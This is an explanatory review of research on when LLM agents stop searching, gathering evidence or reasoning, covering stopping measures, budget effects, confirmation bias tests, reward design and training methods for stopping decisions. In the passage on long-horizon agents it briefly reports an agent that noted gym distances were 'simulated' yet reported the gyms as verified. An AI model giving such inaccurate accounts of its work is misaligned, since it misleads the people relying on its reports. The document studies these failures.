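| Agent | Answers after useless, useless, useless, useless | Answers after useless, useful, useless, useless | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | +0.30 |
| B | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| C | 5% | 30% | −0.25 |

Both histories contain four results and end in a useless one, so neither the number of results nor the latest result can explain a difference in how often an agent stops. Agent A stops more often after an unbroken run of useless results, so its stopping depends on that run. Agent B is equally likely to stop after either history, as it would be if it considered only the number of results. Agent C stops more often when it has found something useful. The actual measure averages the difference in stopping rates over decisions made after three to six results. It leaves out the last action, when an agent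 has to answer or get nothing.

A comparison without time-matching can easily mislead a tester. The researchers first planned to compare how often agents answered after four or five failures with how often they answered after one or two. On that measure, a simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action, regardless of the evidence, scored +0.5.

The contrast has to be read alongside how often the agent answers, because an agent that never stops also scores zero. So does an agent that would stop after seven useless results but has only eight actions. A negative score isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent that has found something useful may have good reason to answer.

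The four open models, whose weights anyone can download, scored between −0.11 and −0.02 when left alone. The researchers checked whether earlier useful results explained these scores by fitting a statistical model that estimated the effect of useless results separately. For the three smaller models, each additional useless result lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points, when it should have raised that chance.

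Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose unaided stopping partly followed the evidence. It scored +0.12 on a version of the contrast based on when the tool actually failed. But the researchers tested it on only 100 questions, and it still often searched until it ran out of actions.

### What happened when agents were told more

Perhaps the agents kept searching because they lacked some piece of information, such as how many actions they had. Zhang and colleagues tested several possibilities. The table shows the results for two of the small models, with accuracy averaged over the six conditions:

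| Change | Llama-3.1-8B correct | Llama-3.1-8B contrast | Qwen3-8B correct | Qwen3-8B contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | −0.02 | 44.8% | −0.06 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 26.9% | −0.19 | 42.3% | −0.32 |
| Stated budget | 31.2% | −0.10 | 46.4% | −0.20 |
| Stated cost | 31.7% | −0.17 | 45.8% | −0.19 |
| Stated rule | 26.7% | +0.09 | 43.9% | −0.18 |
| Visible count | 26.6% | −0.14 | 42.6% | −0.15 |
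| Enforced rule | 32.8% | +0.37 | 47.4% | +0.33 |

Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer from memory, but not because of the evidence. When the tool was set to recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of the questions before it had seen any real result.

The stated budget told agents that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and a counter showed how many actions were left. This made the small models answer more often when the tool always failed, but 51% to 79% of those answers came on the last action. Their accuracy was close to that of agents under the enforced rule, or higher, so success rates alone would suggest that they had learned when to stop. Doubling the budget showed that they hadn't. These are the results when the tool always failed:

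| Model and change | Typical answering action, budget of 8 | Typical answering action, budget of 16 | Tool calls, budget of 8 | Tool calls, budget of 16 | Correct, budget of 8 | Correct, budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, stated budget | 8th | 16th | 7.0 | 14.4 | 6% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, enforced rule | 6th | 6th | 5.1 | 5.2 | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B, stated budget | 8th | 16th | 5.8 | 12.0 | 20% | 18% |
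| Qwen3-8B, enforced rule | 6th | 6th | 5.1 | 5.5 | 15% | 16% |

When told their budget, both models waited until the new deadline to answer, making about twice as many calls for no benefit. If searches are free, waiting doesn't lower accuracy, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better by waiting in this test. The waste matters when searches take time or money, and a test that uses only one budget won't reveal it.

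When told that each call would lose them 0.05 points and a correct answer would earn 1 point, the small models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better, answering nearly every question when the tool always failed. Across all six conditions, its accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher than under the enforced rule, but its contrast was close to zero. An agent can therefore do well on one set of tasks without responding to the run of useless evidence. Doubling its budget would show whether it had found a good stopping time or was basing its stopping time on the deadline.

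Under the stated rule, agents were supposed to answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B partly followed it, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of their judgements. In case agents were losing count, the researchers also wrote each judgement and the running count into the conversation and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. The small models still didn't use the count to decide when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 19% to 36%, but it did so by answering early regardless of the evidence.

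Under the enforced rule, the harness removed the search and lookup tools after five "useless" judgements in a row, so the agent could only answer. The positive contrast therefore results from the rule's design, and the change in accuracy is more informative. Accuracy rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some of that gain came simply from stopping. When the harness acted on random "useless" signals as frequent as the model's own, Qwen2.5-7B still got about three-quarters of the improvement. Qwen3-8B got only about a fifth, so the accuracy of its judgements mattered much more.

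Whether the rule helps also depends on how soon a source recovers. The researchers chose the limit of five using development questions, in a setting where tools recovered after at most three failures. In an extra test where the tool recovered after five, the rule ended the search just before the tool recovered, which lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B.

Agents might also have stayed with the failing tool because they had no other way to get evidence. The researchers therefore added a slower backup search that always worked. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B usually switched after the first useless result, which was sensible. But when the main tool always failed, Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17% of questions. Its accuracy was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

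### How the same insensitivity causes early stopping

Most of these agents searched too long, but an agent that ignores its evidence can just as easily stop too soon, depending on the questions in the test. For example, an agent that always answers after six searches does four unnecessary searches on a question that the second one settles, and stops four searches short on a question that needs ten.

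Qwen3-32B made both errors. Without reasoning, it answered only 11% of questions when the tool always failed. With reasoning on, it answered 97% of them from memory, but it also answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result when the tool would have recovered after two failures. Its contrast was +0.01, so reasoning had changed when the model stopped without making that decision depend on the evidence.

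Agents can stop after a fairly consistent amount of work even when nobody gives them a limit. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), coding agents wrote programs to play video games, ran their own experiments, and decided when they had finished, without being told of any budget or deadline. Agents that hadn't seen a result showing that the task was solved tended to stop after reading and writing a certain amount of text. That amount depended mostly on the model and very little on the game, and ranged from about 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol.

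The pattern holds only for medians, and individual sessions with the same model and game varied two- to threefold. Huang and Xiao also fitted it after seeing the data, and they don't claim that the models contain a counter. GPT-6 Astra was the exception. In all 14 sessions it ended itself, it had already seen a result showing that the task was solved, and it never stopped right after a failed check. But it solved the games too quickly to show whether it would follow the pattern on harder tasks.

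Making it easier to stop can also cause the opposite error. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repair tasks with an obstacle that only a person could remove, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. Agents collected enough evidence to recognise the obstacle in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34% of runs reached the 80-step limit.

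The agents could already end a run by reporting that their work was unverified. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, only 6.7% of runs hit the limit. But some runs had temporary faults that cleared after two failed calls, and in ten of these the agents handed over the task without waiting for the fault to clear. Nine of the ten were by GPT-5.6 Terra.

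### Clinging to a first hypothesis

An agent that looks only for evidence that supports its first idea can find plenty and still stop with the wrong answer. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this habit in 1960 by telling 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They proposed other sets of three numbers, learned whether each set fitted, and announced the rule when they thought they knew it. The rule was that the numbers increased, but many people first guessed a narrower rule, such as even numbers, and tested only sets that fitted their guess.

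*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on a version of this task, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. Each of the 80 games started with three numbers that fitted four possible rules. For example, 79, 43, 31 fits "all prime", "all positive", "never increasing" and "includes a prime". On each of 45 turns, the model guessed the rule, tested three numbers of its own and learned whether they fitted the actual rule.

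The researchers divided the number of tests that didn't fit the model's current guess by the number that did. In Wason's experiment, this ratio averaged 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for those whose first was wrong. With the ordinary prompt, the models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all of them mostly tested numbers that fitted their guess. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those with higher ratios tended to find it more often.

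The ratio only roughly measures how much a model sticks to its hypothesis, because a test that fits the guess can also disprove it. If the hidden rule is "all positive" and the model guesses "all prime", testing 4, 6, 8 goes against the guess, and the reply "yes" proves the guess wrong. If the hidden rule is "all prime" and the model guesses "all positive", the same test fits the guess, and the reply "no" proves it wrong. Models can also improve for reasons the ratio doesn't measure. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

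Two instructions that psychologists had developed for people improved results for some models. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick a property of its last test and try numbers with the opposite property. "Dual-Goal" tells it to find two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. For the six models that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%. For the five that didn't, Think-in-Opposites raised it from 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%.

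The researchers also trained models to behave this way without the instruction. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tests that the larger Qwen3-32B proposed while following Think-in-Opposites, and its success rate rose from 21% to 59%. Some of the benefit carried over to a different game, in which the model places objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own number tests raised its success rate in this game from 57% to 77%, though giving the original model the instruction raised it to 86%.

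These games show how a model can keep collecting evidence that doesn't test its idea, but they don't show when it would stop. Every game ran for 45 turns, and a model succeeded if any of its guesses was right, even if it later abandoned that guess. A tester could adapt the game by letting the model end it and scoring only the final guess.

In a search task, a tester also has to find out why contrary evidence didn't change the agent's answer. The agent may never have found it, may have seen it in the results without opening it, or may have read it and kept the wrong answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, separated these cases using small sets of documents about invented people and events. When the user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, and its searches turned up contrary evidence 41 points less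 often. GLM-5's accuracy fell by 21 points even though its searches turned up that evidence as often as before. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 lost no accuracy.

In another experiment, Xiao and Yu put a document supporting the wrong answer at the top of the results. Claude Opus 5 gave that answer in 43% of the runs where it didn't open the document supporting the right answer, and in none of the 58 runs where it did. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of runs even after opening the document supporting the right one. The agents chose what to open, so these results don't prove that opening the document caused the difference, but they suggest that more reading would help Opus 5 much more than MiniMax M2.5. Xiao and Yu also found that telling agents to seek contrary evidence could make them open more of it but lower their accuracy.

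Agents ignore contrary evidence in longer tasks too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors through failed runs and finds 68 (72%) in which evidence against the error appeared before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, assigned to check a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Prompting agents to look for contradictions might help in the 41 runs where they never mentioned the evidence, but the 19 where they acknowledged it look more like examples of the gap that Zhang and colleagues found between judging and acting.

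### Reading commitment from a model's internal states

A model may settle on an answer before it writes that it has decided. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small maze. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text also stated a decision, the preferred move had almost always settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

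*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports something similar for multiple-choice exam questions, where researchers could read the final answer from the model's activations well before the model committed to one in its text. A tester who dates the commitment from the text alone may place it too late and attribute the decision to evidence that arrived afterward. The written reasoning can be a better guide when the model has to work the answer out step by step.

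Mehta and Datta looked for commitment by comparing activations across repeated runs of the same question. At each step, a layer of their Llama model produces a list of 8,192 numbers. They took the lists from the fourth step of ten runs and calculated how closely the lists pointed in the same direction. If the runs have settled on the same approach, the lists should be similar, and the runs should continue in similar ways. When the lists were more alike, the number of steps tended to vary less between runs, with a correlation of −0.35. Two other models showed the same pattern.

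Much of this has a simpler explanation. Runs that retrieve the same documents have similar activations and continue similarly. Overlap in retrieved text (correlation −0.63) predicted the variation better than the activations did. Once the researchers accounted for that overlap, the activations added nothing detectable. The link was also absent on the harder half of the questions.

Even where the measure works, it shows only that an agent has settled on an answer, which may be wrong. Activations were about as similar on questions that the agent nearly always got right (0.90 on average) as on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.93). Mehta and Datta made this limit central when they first posted the paper in June 2026. The measure also doesn't show whether the agent settled too early.

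To test whether an agent stopped because of the evidence it found, a tester can copy the conversation just before the agent commits, remove the results that support its conclusion, and let it continue. An agent that commits anyway has low evidence dependence, meaning that removing the evidence hardly changes its decision to commit. It may have already known the answer, which the tester can check by running it without tools.

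To change how firmly the agent settled on one line of reasoning, Mehta and Datta told it to commit to one after the third step. They compared this with adding neutral text of the same length. With the instruction, the number of steps varied 28% less between runs, but the agent was no more accurate.

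## How training changes when agents stop

The reward used in reinforcement learning affects how much evidence an agent gathers, even if the developer never considered when the agent should stop. Developers can also train the stopping decision directly, using examples of when to answer and when to continue.

### What different rewards encourage

Suppose (with invented figures) that an agent is right 20% of the time if it guesses at once, and 40% of the time if it makes three searches first. The table shows the average reward for three habits under four reward schemes:

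| Reward scheme | Guess at once | Search three times, then answer | Never answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 for a right answer, −0.1 per search | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first scheme favours searching on average, but one guess in five still earns the full reward, and a fourth search would cost nothing.

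Deducting 0.1 per search makes guessing the best strategy. Guessing is a mistake if each search should really subtract only a hundredth of the value of a right answer, because searching three times would then be worth 0.37.

If a wrong answer loses a full point, the agent's best policy is never to answer. If it loses half a point, the best policy here is to search, but on harder questions, where three searches raise accuracy only to 30%, the best policy is again not to answer. Whether that is a fault depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

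A model can learn not to answer even without a penalty for errors. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes search agents trained with a reward that gave partial credit for answers sharing words with the correct one. No answer and a wrong answer both earned zero. Training became unstable as the models stopped answering, although the answers they gave stayed about as accurate. Deducting 0.1 for not searching and 0.1 for not answering fixed this and raised the larger model's average accuracy from 39.1% to 42.9%.

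The same kind of reward doesn't always cause this collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) used it on a much smaller model, which kept answering. Their worst results came from a reward that required an exact match, with 22.8% of attempts ending without an answer. That fell to 12.7% with partial credit and 5.0% when correctly formatted failures also earned a small reward. Jayadas and colleagues don't know what triggers the collapse.

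Penalising searches has mixed results too. In *PiCA* (2026), a model penalised for every search learned faster, but its performance collapsed after 100 training steps. *DeepDive* (2025) penalised only redundant searches. Its agent made about 14% fewer tool calls and became more accurate late in training. This approach may be safer because it doesn't penalise useful new searches, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

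### How rewarding success affects exploration

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents find out about unfamiliar surroundings. They used three text-based simulations: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. For each, they listed facts that a competent explorer should discover, such as which places it can reach and objects it can use. They told agents to explore for up to 100 steps, without giving them a task. An agent's "exploration checkpoint coverage" is the share of these facts it discovered.

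Standard reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completed tasks, lowered average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the science simulation, Qwen2.5-7B went from exploring for 63 steps on average to stopping after 7.

The same training nearly tripled Qwen2.5-7B's success on tasks, so exploring less didn't stop it from learning them. Some of the drop in coverage may also come from the unusual instruction, because the researchers had trained the model only on tasks with a goal. Coverage also can't detect over-searching, since an agent that opened every drawer before a simple task would get a perfect score.

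The researchers' remedy was to mix in exploration during training, with one exploration attempt, rewarded for coverage, for every five task attempts. They also tested letting the agent explore before it received its task and write a summary of what it had found. The table shows average success on the tasks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, straight to the task | Qwen2.5-7B, explored first | Qwen3-4B, straight to the task | Qwen3-4B, explored first |
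|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task reward only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Task and exploration rewards | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the models that had received a reward for exploring. Their success rate rose by about two percentage points, but that measure doesn't count the extra steps. Exploration may help more when surroundings change. After the researchers moved objects and altered some rules in the household, the model that had trained on both rewards and explored first had the smallest drop in success rate.

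### Why training can leave early stopping in place

Many reinforcement-learning methods have the model try each problem several times, then make it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. For example, if a model makes five attempts at a problem it solves 5% of the time, all five will fail 77% of the time. An agent that gives up early on hard problems therefore rarely learns that continuing would have helped.

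*Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in models that zoom in on large pictures to find small details. Early in the standard training of Qwen3-VL-8B, all attempts failed in 38% of groups. Training raised the model's accuracy on hard pictures from 42.5% to 50.0%, but nearly all of the gain came in the first few steps. Premature stopping fell by only 5.5 percentage points. The reward included a bonus for finishing in fewer turns, which may have encouraged early stopping.

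The researchers then changed training so that when the model answered wrongly, they deleted the answer, inserted a sentence saying that the evidence was not yet decisive, and forced the model to zoom in again. They repeated this until the model was right or reached its limit. The share of groups in which every attempt failed fell to 23%, and accuracy on hard pictures after training reached 66.0%, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 with a zoom tool.

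Forcing the conventionally trained model to use all its turns raised its accuracy on hard pictures to only 52.8%, so it had to learn how to use the extra turns. In real use nobody can tell the model that its answer is wrong, so the researchers also trained it to judge whether to accept each answer or keep looking. Leaving out that part of the training lowered accuracy across all the pictures from 70.3% to 66.6%.

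### Searching less after finding the evidence

*KARL* shows that training can also reduce the opposite error, continuing to search after finding enough evidence. It rewarded the agent for its final answers and did not penalize searches. It then examined 87 questions for which the original model and two successive trained versions had all retrieved every necessary document. The average number of searches fell from 91 to 52 and then to 32, while accuracy rose from 53% to 64% and then to 71%.

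In all three versions, the agent made most of its searches after it already had everything it needed. When the final version got one of these questions wrong, it had typically made more than 50 such searches. In one successful attempt, it found the answer at step 7 and then made over ten more searches, at least partly to check it. The extra searches may have been reasonable, depending on how reliable the first source was.

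The trained agent also sometimes stopped early. One question had five conditions, and the agent answered after 57 steps in one attempt and after 7 in another, without confirming the last condition in either. Another question required arithmetic on sports statistics. The agent had retrieved the figures it needed, but it kept looking for a page that gave the total, and gave up after 13 searches without answering.

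The agent gave up early more often after training. The developers suggest that it may have learned a false link between short searches and correct answers. That would fit the fact that the original model's longest searches usually failed. A reward can therefore favour short searches even if it doesn't penalise searching.

### Why studies of reinforcement learning disagree

Whether reinforcement learning seems to make agents hasty depends partly on which errors researchers count. On the 87 questions in *KARL*, the agents had found all the evidence, so the results can reveal over-searching but not premature stopping. Ye and colleagues' coverage measure can reveal only insufficient exploration. An agent that halved its searching everywhere could look more efficient on the first measure and narrower on the second. SeekBench counted errors in both directions and found that, after training, agents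 answered prematurely less often but failed to answer more often.

The tasks also differ, which may be why training narrowed exploration in the simulations but led KARL's agent to retrieve a 37% greater variety of documents on one set of questions. An agent that practises in the same few simulations can learn routines that make looking around unnecessary, whereas a search agent needs different documents for every question.

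The training algorithm can change how much an agent searches, even when the reward stays the same. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with three common algorithms. On questions that needed only one fact, the model made about two searches when trained with one algorithm and about one when trained with either of the others. Its accuracy was 51% to 52% in all three cases. Including both penalties in the reward doesn't guarantee a sensible policy either. Ding and colleagues' coding agent was trained with such a reward and always tested first.

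Most of these experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, trained a larger one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in simulated businesses and similar settings. They built each simulation from a mathematical problem that they had already solved, so they knew the best possible result. In one, the agent orders stock without seeing the table of customer demand, and can spend some of its turns finding out hidden facts. Its score is

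score = (agent's result − default result) / (best possible result − default result)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. If a simple default policy earns £100, the best possible policy earns £300 and the agent earns £250, the score is 0.75. Gathering too little information leads to bad orders, while gathering too much uses up turns, so both errors can lower the score.

Training raised the model's average score from 0.20 to 0.82 on five types of problem, three of which it had trained on. A score of 1 is the best possible result for an agent that knows every hidden fact, so even an agent that stops at the right point may score below 1. In one example, the trained model inspected all eight items before committing. In another, where each inspection greatly reduced the net value, the original model made all 14 inspections and finished with −40.71, while the trained model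 stopped after eight and finished with 66.29. These are only two examples, but they suggest that one course of training can teach a model to search thoroughly in one task and stop early in another.

Researchers have less evidence about how training affects the largest commercial models, because outsiders usually see only the finished product. Ye and colleagues measured 89.5% coverage for Claude Opus 4.5 and 49.3% for GPT-4.1, so large models don't all explore narrowly. But GPT-5.6-Sol stopped at the first page of results in the commercial version of Li and colleagues' largest shop. Neither result shows how the models behaved before reinforcement learning.

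### Training on pairs of conversations

The most direct way to teach a model when to stop is to show it examples. But if most of the examples that end in an answer are long, the model may learn to stop when a conversation gets long, whatever it contains. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent this by training on pairs of nearly identical conversations in which the right decision differs.

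They started with simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, and built the pairs as follows:

1. After each question and answer, a separate model diagnosed the patient 50 times from the conversation so far. The share of correct diagnoses was the success rate at that point.
2. The researchers looked for a single question and answer that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. They cut the conversation there and labelled it "terminate".
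3. GPT-4o replaced the last question with a different one, repeatedly if necessary, until the success rate was below 30%. The researchers labelled this version "continue".
4. GPT-4o wrote a reason for each decision, which the researchers placed before the label.

For example, a patient's description of sudden attacks of fear might make it clear that they have panic disorder. The matching conversation would be the same except for the last question, which would be less useful, perhaps about a childhood illness. Both have the same number of questions, so the model can't tell them apart by counting. The researchers added earlier, unfinished conversations and fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 4,780 examples in total.

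The experiments compared CaRT with the original model, with plain fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen examples, and with a fixed budget. The fixed budget stopped every conversation at CaRT's average length, so if CaRT stopped after eight questions on average, the fixed budget asked eight every time. This controls for the number of questions, because a model can raise its success rate just by asking more.

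The original model and the plainly fine-tuned one did about as well as a fixed budget of the same average length, so their choice of when to stop added almost nothing. CaRT did better than its fixed budget and most often stopped at the question that made the diagnosis clear. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which the training data didn't cover. The other two models did worse than their fixed budgets there.

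In mathematics, the model had to decide when to stop reasoning rather than when to stop asking questions. The model trained with CaRT solved more problems from AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, than the original model or one trained with plain fine-tuning, and it used fewer tokens. The pairs were less closely matched here because changing one step rarely changed the outcome, so the researchers removed several. This made the "continue" example shorter than its partner, so the model could still use length as a clue to whether it should stop.

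The researchers also tested the pairs and the written reasons separately, and the pairs helped more. In three example conversations, the model with plain fine-tuning became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, regardless of what it had learned so far. Models trained on pairs became much more likely to stop just after the decisive answer. Adding reasons gave a smaller but consistent improvement and made the stopping rate fluctuate less.

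Another test of the reasons gave a less clear result. On 102 new conversations, half of which contained enough information, the original model decided correctly 57% of the time. Training on pairs alone raised this to 85%, but training on pairs with reasons raised it only to 66%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to make the same decision from each model's activations. It was right 77% of the time for the model trained with reasons and 65% for the model trained without them. They conclude that reasons help the model generalise, but they tested the classifier on only about 30 conversations, too few to be sure of a 12-point difference.

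Further reinforcement learning lengthened the model's conversations and didn't improve its performance in mathematics. The experiments tested only part of the stopping problem. A separate model asked the medical questions, so CaRT never had to choose what to ask. The researchers also excluded test conversations that never gave enough information for a diagnosis, so the results don't show whether CaRT would continue indefinitely with a patient whose condition it couldn't identify.

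### Settling on an answer while reasoning

CaRT's mathematical version learned to stop reasoning once further reasoning no longer helped. A model can also choose an answer near the start and spend the rest of its reasoning justifying it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this premature confidence. To detect it, they cut the reasoning off at different points and made the model answer. On one set of common-sense questions, reasoning with premature confidence contained 2.8 times as many logical flaws as reasoning in which confidence grew gradually.

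They then used this measure in reinforcement learning. For each attempt, they cut the reasoning at six points, from the beginning to the end, and had the model answer ten times from each. They multiplied the shares of correct answers at the six points by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5 respectively, added the results, and subtracted a multiple of the total from the attempt's training score.

If the share of correct answers rises steadily from 0% to 100%, the total is −0.70, and subtracting it gives the attempt a bonus. If the model is right from the start, the total is zero and the attempt gets no bonus. The method therefore favours reaching the right answer gradually over giving it immediately, which makes more sense for hard problems than for easy ones.

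The largest gain came in Countdown, a game in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 936 from 467, 55 and 524 by calculating 467 + 524 − 55. On the hard version, Qwen2.5-3B was right 19.1% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 61.1% after the new method. On the easy version, the new method's gain was only 2.2 percentage points.

The method also gave partial credit to failed attempts that came close to the answer, so discouraging early commitment accounts for only part of the 42-point gain. When the researchers applied the method only to successful attempts, the gain was 24 points.

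Ordinary reinforcement learning can make premature confidence worse. During Countdown training, some models stopped reasoning and just wrote an equation. Hard problems don't necessarily discourage this, because training can strengthen only behaviour that a model already shows, and the models rarely built up to an answer gradually on hard problems.

Premature confidence was also more common in larger Qwen3 models before any reinforcement learning. The researchers tested three models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice chemistry questions. Larger models may simply know more of the answers without reasoning, in which case settling early would be harmless. The pattern held when the researchers counted only correct answers, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. Three small models from one family are also weak evidence about much larger ones.

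Committing early within reasoning is different from committing before gathering outside evidence. In Countdown, the model has all the numbers from the start, so looking for more information could not help. In the maze that Okcu and colleagues used, the model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, but it could see the whole map throughout.

In the shop example, an agent could read only the payment log, weigh several explanations, gradually become confident, and restart the wrong service. Another agent could read both logs and immediately see that the database was at fault. A test for premature confidence would flag the second agent and miss the first, which is the one that stopped too early. A tester therefore needs to check both what evidence an agent had when it committed and when its answer stopped changing.

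Settling on an answer early could still make an agent search less, because an agent that is already confident in its answer has little reason to look further. Gai and colleagues didn't test this, since their models had no way to gather more evidence. A developer could test this by applying their method to an agent with a search tool and measuring whether it makes more useful searches or just reasons for longer before giving the same answer.

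## A full example: teaching a model when to close an investigation

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* follows one problem from test design through training. It gives models the files of real investigations and asks them to close each case if the evidence establishes a cause and leave it open otherwise.

One case concerns a small aeroplane that failed to climb. The researchers removed names and places, but the details match an accident at Gorham, New Hampshire, in June 2016. The plane settled back onto the runway twice, rose about 20 feet on the third attempt and hit trees. A mechanic later reported low compression in one engine cylinder. But the mechanic had worked without the official supervision that was supposed to be in place, and investigators couldn't reach the mechanic afterwards and had no maintenance records. The official finding, reproduced in *Aviation Accident Summary ERA16LA220*,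 was a partial loss of engine power "for undetermined reasons".

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with no special training, treated the weak cylinder as proof of a serious engine defect and closed the case. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also closed the case, blaming reduced engine power, even though it wrote that the mechanical reason for the low compression could not be determined. A version of Qwen3.5-9B that the researchers had trained left the case open, citing the unsupervised test and the missing records.

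Gemini's answer is close to the official finding. It counts as wrong because the study treats a case as open when the evidence establishes an event, such as a loss of power, but not its cause. Another tester might reasonably accept the loss of power as the cause of the crash, so a test like this needs an explicit rule about how far back an explanation must trace the causes.

### How an investigation works

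The researchers call their dataset Nautil, which they read as "not until". It contains 731 cases:

| Source | Cases | Should close | Should stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four transport and chemical-safety boards | 140 | 110 | 30 |
| US aviation accident reports | 142 | 19 | 123 |
| US vehicle-defect investigations | 130 | 7 | 123 |
| Server incidents at an internet company | 319 | 259 | 60 |

The model starts with a short brief, a few items of evidence (usually four), and a list of neutral titles for the rest of the file. Half of the files have at least 115 items, and the largest has 682. On each turn, the model writes a note about its current hypotheses and can request up to 12 more items. Within 15 turns, it must either close the case and cite evidence for the cause, or leave the case open and name what is missing.

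For the first three sources, the right decision comes from the official report. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, split each report into items of evidence and removed sentences that hinted at the conclusion. The researchers checked 247 of the hidden reference answers and found errors in about 4%.

The server incidents have no official report, so GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model that also wrote the training examples, decided which ones should close. These decisions proved unreliable. When GPT-6 Sol later investigated 39 of the incidents it had labelled as ones that should close, under the same rules as the other models, it closed only five. The main results therefore use 64 test cases with official reports, of which 23 should close and 41 should stay open.

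Nautil can't show whether a model kept requesting evidence after it had enough, because an official finding doesn't show how much of the file the model needed to read. It also can't fully distinguish patience from haste when a model leaves a case open, because the model may have stopped before requesting an item that would have settled the case.

### When the source gives away the answer

As the table shows, the boards usually determined a cause, while the aviation and vehicle-defect reports usually didn't. Suppose a program reads no evidence, closes every case from the boards, and leaves the others open. On the 64 test cases, it would close 18 of the 23 that should close (78.3%) and leave open 36 of the 41 that should stay open (87.8%). The average of those two percentages, called balanced accuracy, is 83.0. A program that closed every case would score 50.

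A model could learn the same shortcut during training, because a report on a train accident looks quite different from one on a faulty air bag. It would then appear to detect when there was enough evidence, much as a program could have passed one of Aggarwal's tests by looking for the word "will".

To prevent this, the researchers also calculate balanced accuracy within each source and average the three results. The program scores exactly 50 on this measure because it makes the same decision for every case from a given source. But only two of the vehicle-defect test cases should close, so one mistake on either lowers the average by about 8 points.

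### Removing the grounds for a conclusion

A second test measures evidence dependence by removing the evidence for a case's conclusion. GPT-6 Sol, which had access to the official findings, had written a reference answer for each case. The researchers treated the items cited in that answer as the evidence for the conclusion. They removed those items from one version of the case file and removed the same number of other items from a control version.

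In one vehicle-defect case, the official finding was that faulty connectors could disable a side air bag. The file included thousands of warranty claims, a manufacturer's campaign to repair the connectors, and crash tests with the air bags disabled. The researchers' fine-tuned model closed the case when they removed two unrelated items, but left it open when they removed the repair campaign and the crash tests, because the warranty claims alone showed only a possible fault. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B closed the case based on the warranty claims.

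A model might leave a case open just because it has less to read, so the control is necessary. Both versions have the same number of items from the same source, so neither the item count nor the source can explain a difference in how often the model closes them.

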